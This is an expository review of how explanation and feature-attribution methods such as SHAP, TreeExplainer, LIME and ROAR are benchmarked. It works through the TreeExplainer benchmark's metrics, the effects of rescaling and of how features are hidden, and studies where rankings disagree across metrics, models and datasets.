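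The preprint counts eight explanation methods and the journal version ten. SHAP's *experiments.py*, the file that sets up the benchmark's runs, lists ten for tree models:

| Method | How it gets its attributions |
|---|---|
| TreeExplainer, path dependent | Shapley values, following both branches at a hidden feature |
| TreeExplainer, interventional | Shapley values, with 200 background examples |
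| Kernel SHAP | Estimated Shapley values, from 1,000 samples and a baseline of feature means |
| Sampling SHAP | Estimated Shapley values, from 1,000 samples |
| Saabas | Changes in expected output along the tree's own path |
| LIME | A linear model fitted to 1,000 altered copies of the input |
| MAPLE | A linear model fitted to the training examples most like the input |
| Gain | Global: how much the splits on a feature improve the model's fit |
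| Mean absolute TreeExplainer | Global: the average size of a feature's Shapley values |
| Random | Random numbers |

For the kidney data, the "absolute" tests measure accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random patient who reached kidney failure above a random patient who didn't. For the synthetic data, they use R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for.

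### From scores to a ranking

Runtime comes in seconds and the other metrics have their own units, so nobody can average the raw scores. Lundberg and colleagues first rescale each metric so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{worst}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

They do this separately for each kind of model. The main figure therefore has three grids, each with a row for every method and a column for every metric, sorted by average rescaled score. With ten methods and 15 metrics, the grids contain 450 values for the kidney data alone. Plots of the original scores are in the supplementary files.

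TreeExplainer had the best overall score on the kidney data and both synthetic datasets. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that it "consistently outperforms other alternatives". However, the overall score is an average, so another method could have scored higher on some of the metrics.

Saabas did better on models with more trees, as Lundberg and colleagues had predicted from their convergence proof. This is a weak test of the prediction because the benchmark has one model type with a single tree and two with many, and the types also differ in how the algorithm builds the trees. Rescaling also means that Saabas can gain on a metric simply because the worst method got worse. A better test would add trees to one kind of model a few at a time and measure how far Saabas values are from exact Shapley values.

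The global measures did badly as local explanations because their scores have no signs. For the model from the previous section, $f = 4a + 2b - 3c$ with all inputs equal to 1, a global measure might give the three features scores of 4, 2 and 3. With the correct explanation, "keep positive" restores $a$ and then $b$ and leaves $c$ hidden, for outputs of 0, 4, 6 and 6. With the global measure, it restores $a$, $c$ and then $b$, for outputs of 0, 4, 1 and 3. In "keep negative", the correct explanation leads to $c$ being restored, and the output falls to −3. The global measure gives no feature a negative score, so nothing is restored and the output stays at 0.

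Twelve of the 18 hiding tests depend on signs in this way. The other six ignore signs, and in those the global measure ranks this example's features perfectly. Global measures therefore score poorly for two reasons. They give every patient the same attributions, and they can't distinguish a feature that raises the risk from one that lowers it. The "absolute" tests show the first problem more clearly. The most useful comparison in those tests is between TreeExplainer and mean absolute TreeExplainer, because both start from the same Shapley values but only TreeExplainer adapts them to the patient.

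### What changed before publication

| | Preprint (2019) | Journal version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods | 8 | 10 |
| Metrics | 21 | 15 |
| Ways of hiding a feature | Mean, random sample, imputation | Mean, random sample |
| Hiding tests | 18 | 12 |
| Other metrics | 3 | 3 |

Even the preprint's count of 21 metrics seems to apply only to the kidney data, because Lundberg and colleagues report 13 in their captions for the synthetic datasets.

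The six metrics that disappeared are the ones that use imputation. They remain in SHAP's *experiments.py* only as comments, which the program ignores. They may have been dropped because imputation needs far more training rows than features, according to the notes to SHAP's benchmark code. This seems less of a problem for the kidney data, which have about 32 visits per feature.

A change in the theory may matter more. In the journal version, Lundberg and colleagues adopt the marginal (interventional) value function, which ignores the correlations that imputation relies on. A metric that rewards giving credit to correlated features seems out of place when the aim is to explain what the model does under intervention.

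The published ranking rests on a less varied set of tests than the preprint's. Both of the remaining ways of hiding features ignore correlations, and they match how some of the competing methods work. Interventional TreeExplainer fills hidden features from background examples, much as the "resample" tests do, and this version of Kernel SHAP fills them with means, as the "mask" tests do. None of the ten methods imputes values the way the dropped tests did. TreeExplainer also came first in the preprint, when those tests were part of the score, which counts in its favour.

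### How many separate tests are there?

TreeExplainer was certain to score perfectly on local accuracy and consistency, because exact Shapley values always have both properties. A third metric was runtime, and Lundberg and colleagues designed the algorithm to be fast. Speed is useful when explaining thousands of predictions, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are correct.

These three metrics make up a seventh of the preprint's total and a fifth of the journal version's. With a plain average, a rival that came last on all three while TreeExplainer came first would have to lead by 0.17 points per hiding test to tie in the preprint, and by 0.25 in the journal version. LIME could be close to last on all three, since it guarantees neither property and must run the model on 1,000 altered copies.

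Saabas starts at much less of a disadvantage. It is fast and locally accurate, so only the consistency rating is biased against it. Like TreeExplainer, it has no sampling error. Saabas is therefore the most informative method to compare with TreeExplainer, because when TreeExplainer scores higher, most of the difference must come from the hiding tests.

The comparison between TreeExplainer and Kernel SHAP provides less evidence about which definition of an attribution is best, because both methods are designed to compute Shapley values. On the kidney data, Kernel SHAP had to estimate 333 attributions from 1,000 samples, or about three samples per feature. Some of its errors must come from having so few samples. But TreeExplainer also came first on the synthetic data, where Kernel SHAP had about 17 samples per feature, so the shortage on the kidney data can't fully explain TreeExplainer's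 lead.

The hiding tests also overlap. In the example model, "keep positive" gives outputs of 0, 4 and 6 for the correct explanation, and "remove positive" gives 3, −1 and −3. Each pair adds up to 3. When features don't interact, the output with some features kept plus the output with the same features removed is always the same total, so the score on one test determines the score on the other.

For a linear model with independent features, the three ways of hiding a feature also give the same average output, because random samples average to the mean, which is also the best estimate of an independent feature. All six "positive" tests then produce one result and all six "negative" tests produce another, so twelve of the preprint's metrics would amount to two. Interactions in real tree models make the results differ, but the tests still share the same basic procedure and shouldn't count as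 18 separate pieces of evidence.

One of the synthetic datasets comes close to this extreme case, since its features are independent and its outcome is linear. Hama and colleagues showed that Shapley values give the best insertion order when features don't interact, so the win on this dataset was almost certain in advance. It wasn't guaranteed, because trees only approximate a linear function and may add some interactions. Even so, this win is much weaker support than the one on the kidney data, where ranking features by Shapley value need not give the best curve.

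### What the rescaling hides

A rescaled score shows where a method stands between the best and worst scores, but not how far apart those scores are. Suppose two methods score 0.90 and 0.89 on a metric and random attributions score 0.20. After rescaling, the two methods get 1.00 and 0.99. Without the random attributions, they would get 1.00 and 0.00.

The first half of this problem appears in SHAP's later benchmark notebook, which rescales scores in a similar way. Random attributions scored so far below the real methods that the notebook also plots the results without them. The TreeExplainer benchmark includes random attributions too. On metrics where they scored worst, a clear lead in its main figure probably reflects a real gap, but on the other metrics a small difference can fill the whole scale.

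Rescaling can even reverse a ranking. In this invented example, methods P and Q keep the same scores throughout, and only a third method's score on metric 2 changes:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Average if the third method scores 0 and 0 | Average if the third method scores 0 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Q | 80 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

P wins when the third method does badly on both metrics. When that method improves on metric 2, the scale shrinks to the range from 80 to 100, P's ten-point deficit becomes half the scale, and Q wins. So adding two methods, as the journal version did, could in principle have reordered the other eight. TreeExplainer stayed first after that change and the removal of six metrics, which suggests that its rank isn't an artifact of the scaling, though the order further down the list is less certain.

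The grids also show only the average over the ten training splits for each method and metric. They omit the spread across the splits, which would indicate whether a small lead is more than chance.

### Who set the test

According to the journal version's statement of contributions, Scott Lundberg designed algorithms and metrics and ran experiments. The same research group developed four of the ten methods: both versions of TreeExplainer, its global average and Kernel SHAP. This is not unusual for a paper that introduces a method, but it means the people who decided what counts as a good explanation already had a view about which methods were best.

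MAPLE's low scores show how much that decision matters. Lundberg and colleagues say in a note to the main figure that MAPLE tends to do poorly on these metrics because it models the function's local gradient, or slope, rather than the effect of hiding a feature. If $a$ is 0.1 in the example model and the other inputs are still 1, the slope for $a$ is 4, the steepest of the three, but hiding $a$ changes the output by only 0.4, the least of the three. A slope-based explanation ranks $a$ first and does badly on "keep positive", even though it describes the slopes correctly. A benchmark that measured the effect of moving each feature slightly would favour MAPLE.

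On the other hand, Lundberg and colleagues based the hiding tests on earlier evaluations rather than inventing them to suit TreeExplainer. Their sources included the papers that introduced ROAR and DeepLIFT, but also Lundberg and Lee's own 2017 paper. They hid features in more than one way so that the result wouldn't depend on a single choice.

They also published the code, so other researchers can add a method or change the weights. Rerunning the main figure is harder, because the kidney data are available only from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. The synthetic datasets don't have this restriction. The group also released mortality records for 14,407 people, with 79 features, alongside its code, but the benchmark's list of runs doesn't include them.

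## How much does the score depend on the way features are hidden?

A model usually learns only from complete inputs, so an input with hidden features may be unlike anything in its training data. If the output drops, the hidden features may have been important, or the model may have handled the unfamiliar input poorly. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a patient with anaemia but a normal hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). Replacing a low hematocrit with an average value could create such a record, and the model would have had no real examples of one to learn from.

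When pixels are hidden, a network can lose accuracy largely because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so only about 13 of the 76 points lost seem to reflect the missing information.

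Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the cause of a drop is unambiguous for a given trained model, because changing the features changed the prediction. They worry instead about what determines the model's response to the changed input. Suppose a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a metric hides the word by replacing it with a special mask token. The model never saw that token while learning the task, so its output depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

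### A feature and its copy

Suppose the model is $f = 10a$, and a second feature, $b$, always equals $a$. Both have a mean of 0 and equal 1 for the input we want to explain. If we keep only $b$, masking sets $a$ to 0, so the output is 0. Imputation estimates from $b$ that $a$ is 1, so the output is 10.

The table gives the areas under the curve for two explanations, with each step one unit wide as before.

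| Explanation $(a, b)$ | Keep positive, mask (higher is better) | Keep positive, impute (higher is better) | Remove positive, mask (lower is better) | Remove positive, impute (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With imputation, the explanation that gives all the credit to $b$ gets a perfect score on "keep positive", although the model never uses $b$. On "remove positive", the correct explanation scores as badly as the wrong one, because imputation restores $a$ after we remove it. This is an extreme case of imputation's bias towards correlated features, which Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge.

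Whether this is a fault depends on whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data, a distinction drawn by Chen and colleagues. The marginal Shapley values are 10 and 0, which match how the model works. The conditional values are 5 and 5, because either feature alone is enough to determine the output. But the imputed metric doesn't clearly favour being true to the data either, since it also gives full marks to (0, 10).

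Masking has a different weakness. Because $a$ and $b$ never differ in the data, the models $10a$ and $60a - 50b$ make the same prediction for every real input, and the data favour neither. Masking $b$ leaves the first model's output at 10 but raises the second's to 60. Someone who wants to know how the second model responds to changes should accept attributions of 60 and −50. Hase and colleagues object that such numbers are an accident of training, which is a fair objection if the goal is to find out what the model learned about the world.

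### Retraining after removal

ROAR is meant to eliminate the confusion by training new models on the altered inputs. Hooker and colleagues use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour and train new networks from random weights on the results. If the method found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, which required 540 modified datasets with five networks trained on each.

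Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, although all three seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped the retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random either. Results were far better for SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and for VarGrad, which takes their variance.

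Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR scores models other than the one explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. A case where accuracy doesn't fall is harder to interpret. If we remove $a$ from the data in our example, a new model learns to use $b$, and accuracy doesn't fall until both are removed. ROAR therefore gives the same result as imputation. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR more as an indicator of the key features in a dataset than of the features a particular model uses.

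The difference also affects the artificial test that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR identified the ranking as the worst possible. But all 16 features share a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the uninformative ones to cancel it (statisticians call these suppressor variables). Removing them therefore damages the original model, so the quick fall was a correct result about that model, and ROAR's result was correct about the data.

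Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out of their metrics but don't say when they think it misleads. One plausible case is a feature that duplicates another, since they aimed to explain existing models.

### When the mask reveals the class

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a grey patch where the object was. The retrained network can use the position of the patch to get the answer. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

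In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the masks, which record just the positions of the pixels a method would remove, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is ROAD ("remove and debias"). It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where missing pixels touch, ROAD solves for their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that the filled-in pixels are hard for a network to detect.

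Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods using this filling and using a constant colour to fill the hidden features. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
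| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once they used the noisy filling. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR, and the score again describes the original model rather than a retrained one.

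However, ROAD brings back the problem of the copied feature. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so when ROAD removes an isolated pixel, it fills the gap with nearly the original value. An explanation that highlights scattered pixels will therefore tend to get less credit than one that highlights a solid block, even if the model relies on the scattered pixels. The gain in consistency may also not hold for other models and datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that ROAD did no better than simple baselines on a more varied set of both.

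Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised in 2026, found a preference for blocks in ROAR as well. They compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same area from photographs of birds. Neither choice uses any information about a model, so neither deserves to win. The retrained networks' accuracy was:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
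|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Low accuracy counts as a good score, so a random rectangle looks like a much better explanation than random pixels. Song and colleagues then blurred the attributions of real methods, which made the removed areas more solid. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. They point out that blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the attributions.

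That argument is weaker than it seems, because blurring could make a noisy explanation more faithful by averaging out the noise. Yeh and colleagues found something similar when they averaged explanations over nearby inputs. The rectangles are better evidence of a bias because they contain no signal to clean up.

Without retraining, explanations that highlight scattered pixels can score better instead. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested removal in random order and concluded that the output falls partly because of the isolated altered pixels themselves, as well as the lost information. An explanation's shape alone can therefore raise or lower its score, and the direction depends on whether the evaluators retrain the model.

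### Training models to expect hidden features

Another approach is to train the model on inputs with hidden features before explaining it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text in a training batch, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When they hid random words at test time, the models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

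Scores changed considerably too. One metric used by Hase and colleagues, sufficiency, measures how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the words an explanation selects, so lower is better. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search for the best words gave a score of −1.5 points with the ordinary model, which means the model was slightly more confident with most of the words missing. With the specially trained model, the same search gave a score of 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues think it was easier to get a good score with the ordinary model because unfamiliar inputs can push its confidence to extremes, which would make its better score partly an artifact.

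*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar treatment to RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. A statistical test confirmed that the model no longer treated texts with masked words as unusual.

This approach scores the same model that people use, and it can score single explanations, which ROAR can't. But it doesn't help a hospital check a model already in use unless the hospital will replace it. The training can also change which features a model relies on. In our example, a model that is often trained with $a$ or $b$ hidden, and can tell a hidden value from a real zero, will learn to predict 10 from either. Attributions of 5 and 5 are then true to both the model and the data, but the dispute disappears only because the training has changed the model we are explaining.

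*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) takes a narrower approach. It fine-tunes a network on images with one patch deleted, then checks whether the patches with the highest attributions are those whose deletion lowers the output most. The deletions don't depend on the image's content, so they can't reveal the class. The scores were almost the same for five networks fine-tuned with different random seeds. But if two patches carry the same information, as $a$ and $b$ do, deleting either one alone may change nothing, and the metric would treat both as unimportant.

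*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and uses that copy to score every method. To test an explanation, it removes a random selection of the top-ranked features rather than all of them, and never more than the share of features hidden during fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, the copy cannot learn which mask shapes go with which class.

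The metric was tested on explanations assumed to be good, with increasing amounts of random noise mixed in. A working metric should rank the noisier versions lower. The table gives the correlation between the metric's ranking and the correct order when top-ranked pixels were removed from CIFAR-100 images, with signs set so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards. R-Fidelity uses the same kind of partial removal without fine-tuning.

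| Metric | Noise added to SmoothGrad-Squared | Noise added to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal, original model | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

ROAR ranked the versions of Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image, almost exactly backwards. A bias towards solid blocks should have favoured the versions with less noise, so something else must have outweighed it. Zheng and colleagues suggest leakage through the masks and problems in retraining as causes. When they kept the top-ranked pixels and removed others, all four metrics put the versions in the correct order.

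These results show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, which is easier than choosing between two credible methods. It also computes its scores on a fine-tuned copy of the model, and in our example that copy might learn to use $b$ when the original uses only $a$. Hase and colleagues had already criticised an earlier proposal for relying on a separate evaluation model.

### Can a better replacement settle it?

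Image researchers often call these tests pixel flipping, and they call the way hidden pixels are replaced an occlusion strategy. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show how much the strategy matters using three attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, plain gradients (often called saliency) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through a network. They replaced pixels either with parts of random training images or with content that a diffusion model generated to fit the rest of the picture.

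| Replacement | Order of removal | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training images | Most influential first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |
| Random training images | Least influential first | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential first | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

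Changing either the replacement or the order moves Integrated Gradients from first to last, and changing both moves it back to first.

Blücher and colleagues compare ways of hiding features by replacing random patches and measuring the average probability the model still assigns to its original class. They treat a high average as a sign that the model's responses are reliable. The choice of replacement affected this average most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patches' shape. Even two networks with the same architecture responded differently to patches of constant colour, because one had learned during training to ignore them. People therefore can't judge by eye whether a replacement will disrupt a model's predictions.

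A high average can also mean that the replacement has restored the hidden information. In our example, hiding one of the two features at random gives an average output of 5 with masking and 10 with imputation. The average is lower with masking because the model depends on $a$, not because masking confuses the model, so the higher average doesn't show that imputation is more reliable.

Blücher and colleagues combine the two orders of removal into one score, the gap between the curve for removing the least influential features first and the curve for removing the most influential first. A confusing replacement lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. They report consistent rankings across 40 strategies for hiding features. In the copied-feature example, masking gives a gap of 10 for the explanation (10, 0) and −10 for (0, 10), while imputation gives 0 for both. The combined score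 avoids the contradiction between the two orders, but with imputation it still doesn't show which feature the model uses.

### When the method and the metric hide features in the same way

A method can get a good infidelity score just because the metric hides features the same way the method does. The example with the copied feature shows how large this advantage can be. The table gives the infidelity of the two sets of Shapley values, averaged over hiding $a$, hiding $b$ and hiding both.

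| Explanation | Metric uses masking (lower is better) | Metric uses imputation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0): marginal Shapley values | 0 | 33.3 |
| (5, 5): conditional Shapley values | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Both explanations are exact Shapley values, so neither contains estimation error. The marginal values score better when the metric uses masking, and the conditional values score better when it uses imputation. If a benchmark used only one of these metrics, its method of replacing hidden features would determine which explanation scored better.

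The advantage is greatest when a method searches directly for the best score. Hase and colleagues' method tries up to 1,000 sets of words, hides the rest as the metric does, and keeps the set that scores best. It beat LIME on sufficiency on every dataset, by up to 12.9 points. Even random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues think it is reasonable to optimise the score once a model has been trained on inputs with hidden words. That is fair if the user wants a small set of sufficient words, but a higher score doesn't show that LIME's attributions are worse estimates of each word's effect.

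Benchmark designers can limit this advantage by scoring every method with several replacements for hidden features, including some that none of the methods use, and reporting the results separately instead of averaging them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind published attributions. Stating the metric's assumptions as well would let readers see which methods hide features the same way the metric does.

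## Do rankings hold across metrics, models and datasets?

Several groups have tested many explanation methods on many metrics to find out whether any method is best in general. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) and *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) used tabular data such as credit and census records. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LATEC benchmark, built from images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points). Klotz and colleagues used satellite images.

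| Study | Methods | Metrics | Models | Datasets | Highest-ranked methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 6 | 11 | 16 | 8 | Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME on faithfulness; Integrated Gradients on stability |
| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 20 | 9 network designs | 9 | Expected Gradients on faithfulness and robustness |
| Sithakoul and colleagues | 6 | 9 | 2 types | About 50 | Sampled Shapley values on most faithfulness metrics; LIME on complexity |
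| Klotz and colleagues | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | Grad-CAM on the average of all metrics |

LATEC covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. Expected Gradients, a SHAP-family method that averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, ranked highest overall. On images, it had the best average rank for robustness but came last of 17 methods on all three complexity metrics, which means it spread attribution over more pixels than any other method.

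No method led consistently in the satellite study either. On IROF, a faithfulness metric that hides whole segments of an image instead of single pixels, the best method was DeepLIFT on one dataset, Occlusion (which covers one patch at a time) on another and Grad-CAM on the third. However, DeepLIFT had the best local Lipschitz estimate on all three.

Klotz and colleagues also scored random numbers as if they were explanations. These got the best score, 0.97 on average, on the randomisation metric that compares explanations for two different classes, because two sets of random numbers are uncorrelated. Random numbers also came first on average sensitivity, a robustness metric, on two of the three datasets, so a benchmark with only those two metrics would have ranked them first.

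Many such studies take their metrics from Quantus, a software toolkit by Anna Hedström and colleagues. It offers 37 metrics, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists in six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics (which check properties such as local accuracy). Quantus has no public ranking of methods. Sithakoul and colleagues point out that some of the 37 metrics overlap or are versions of one another, so averaging all of them would count some ideas several times.

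### Two benchmarks with opposite results for SHAP

OpenXAI and BEExAI both use tabular data, but SHAP does badly on faithfulness in one and well in the other. The table gives OpenXAI's results for a logistic regression model of home-equity credit applications, averaged over 1,000 test cases. The last column shows how much perturbing the features that an explanation ranks highest changes the predicted probability.

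| Method | Rank correlation with ground truth (higher is better) | Change in prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.00 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.039 |

The ground truth here seems to be the model's coefficients. In logistic regression, the gradient is the coefficients times a common factor, so gradients were bound to score perfectly. Shapley values also depend on how far the applicant is from the average on each feature, so they can rank the features differently and still be correct. SHAP's low score therefore doesn't mean its attributions are wrong.

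Integrated Gradients also got a perfect score. This is surprising because it normally multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, and a simpler method that multiplies gradients by the input scored only 0.29. Agarwal and colleagues presumably used a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication, so a method's name doesn't fully specify what a benchmark tested.

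Most of BEExAI's faithfulness metrics replace features with zero and measure the effect. On four of the six, sampled Shapley values ranked first on more than 59% of the datasets for neural networks, while no other method ranked first on more than 12%. For predicting diamond prices, Shapley values had a faithfulness correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.30 for plain gradients.

The two benchmarks also use different datasets and software, but the rankings probably reverse mainly because OpenXAI's ground truth rewards explanations that measure slopes, while BEExAI's metrics reward explanations that measure the effects of hiding features. The same difference hurt MAPLE's results in the TreeExplainer benchmark. Even within BEExAI, gradients led on infidelity, ranking first on 45% of the datasets for neural networks. This may be because infidelity favours the gradient when the changes to the input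 are tiny, as Yeh and colleagues proved.

### Turning many scores into one ranking

A common way to combine metrics is to put the scores on the same scale and average them, as Lundberg and colleagues did for TreeExplainer. According to Klein and colleagues, so did Li and colleagues, who built the M4 benchmark for image and text models. Klein and colleagues prefer ranks, because raw scores can be extremely skewed and have no meaning of their own. For each metric, they:

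1. Standardise the scores and take a method's median for each combination of model and dataset.
2. Average those medians.
3. Rank the methods by the result.

They then average each method's ranks over all the metrics for one property, such as faithfulness. They also report the standard deviation of the ranks, which is large when the metrics disagree.

The table shows how five of LATEC's 17 methods rank on four faithfulness metrics for images. Score-CAM highlights broad regions, as Grad-CAM does. The two attention methods use the weights a Transformer gives to different parts of its input, and one refines those weights with LRP.

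| Method | Insertion | IROF | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Score-CAM | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention with LRP | 4 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Raw attention | 7 | 17 | 6 | 1 |

All four metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, but a different method ranks first on each. The method with the best average rank also depends on which metrics are averaged. DeepLIFT SHAP has the best average for insertion and IROF, at 3, although it comes first on neither. Raw attention has the best average for insertion and infidelity, at 4, and Score-CAM has the best for all four metrics, at 3.75. But over all eleven of LATEC's faithfulness metrics, Score-CAM's average rank is about 8.5, compared with 4.8 for DeepLIFT SHAP.

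Ranks prevent one extreme score from stretching the scale, but adding a third method can still change how two others compare. Suppose P beats Q on one metric and Q beats P on another, so both have an average rank of 1.5. We then add a method R that falls between them on the first metric and below both on the second. P's ranks are still 1 and 2, but Q's are now 3 and 1. P now has the better average rank, 1.5 against Q's 2, although neither method's explanations have changed.

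Ranks also don't show how close the scores were. In BEExAI's diamond example, gradients came first on infidelity with 0.098 and Integrated Gradients second with 0.100, but both scores varied by about 0.003 between runs. BEExAI's main summary counts only first places, so gradients get a full win here. Sithakoul and colleagues therefore also count how often each method came first or second.

A statistical test can help to separate real differences from chance. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, adapted the Nemenyi test, which treats two methods as different only if their average ranks differ by more than

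$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of datasets and $q$ is a constant from a statistical table. With three methods and three datasets, the threshold at the usual 5% level is about 1.9, and the largest possible gap is 2. One method would have to come first on every dataset and the other last on every dataset. Small benchmarks therefore have little chance of establishing a winner, even on one metric.

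### How stable are the rankings?

Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics for one property ranked a method more consistently than chance would. For Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on images, the rankings passed this test in a large majority of cases. For Occlusion, Score-CAM, DeepLIFT and gradients multiplied by the input, they passed in only about 27% of cases, when about 10% would pass by luck. Kernel SHAP's rankings are consistent mostly because it does badly on nearly all the metrics, with an average faithfulness rank of 14 out of 17.

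The choice of model or dataset affected rankings less. Within one kind of data, such as images, most methods kept similar ranks across datasets and network designs. The exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks varied between network designs.

Changing the kind of data had a much larger effect. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds. Images have so many pixels that LIME has to group them into patches, and its results depend heavily on how well the patches suit the picture. A ranking from images is therefore a poor guide to tabular data, which usually have far fewer features.

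Results also conflict between studies. VarGrad did very well in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test, but in the LATEC benchmark, Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement in faithfulness from VarGrad or SmoothGrad. ROAR retrains the networks and LATEC's metrics don't, which may explain some of the difference.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

A benchmark ranks methods over thousands of predictions, but its users often need to explain just one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) defines the "disagreement problem" as several methods giving different explanations for the same prediction by the same model. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84% said they encountered this problem in their day-to-day work.

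Krishna and colleagues proposed six measures of how well two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the explanations have in common. Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same sign, the same rank or both. The other two measures are rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

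These measures can also give very different scores for the same two explanations. For the model $f = 4a + 2b - 3c$ from earlier, with all inputs equal to 1, the correct explanation is (4, 2, −3), and swapping the values for $a$ and $b$ gives (2, 4, −3). By size, the first ranks the features $a$, $c$, $b$ and the second ranks them $b$, $c$, $a$. Their top two features have only $c$ in common, with the same rank and sign in both, so all four top-feature measures give 0.5. But the rank correlation is −1, and none of the three pairs of features is in the same order in both rankings.

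*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses disagreement between explanation methods by adding agreement to the model's training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This spares users from conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. A model could also satisfy the objective by becoming more nearly linear, since several methods that usually differ give the same attributions for a linear model if they use the same baseline. Users would then still not know which method to trust on a more complicated model.

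### When models agree but their explanations don't

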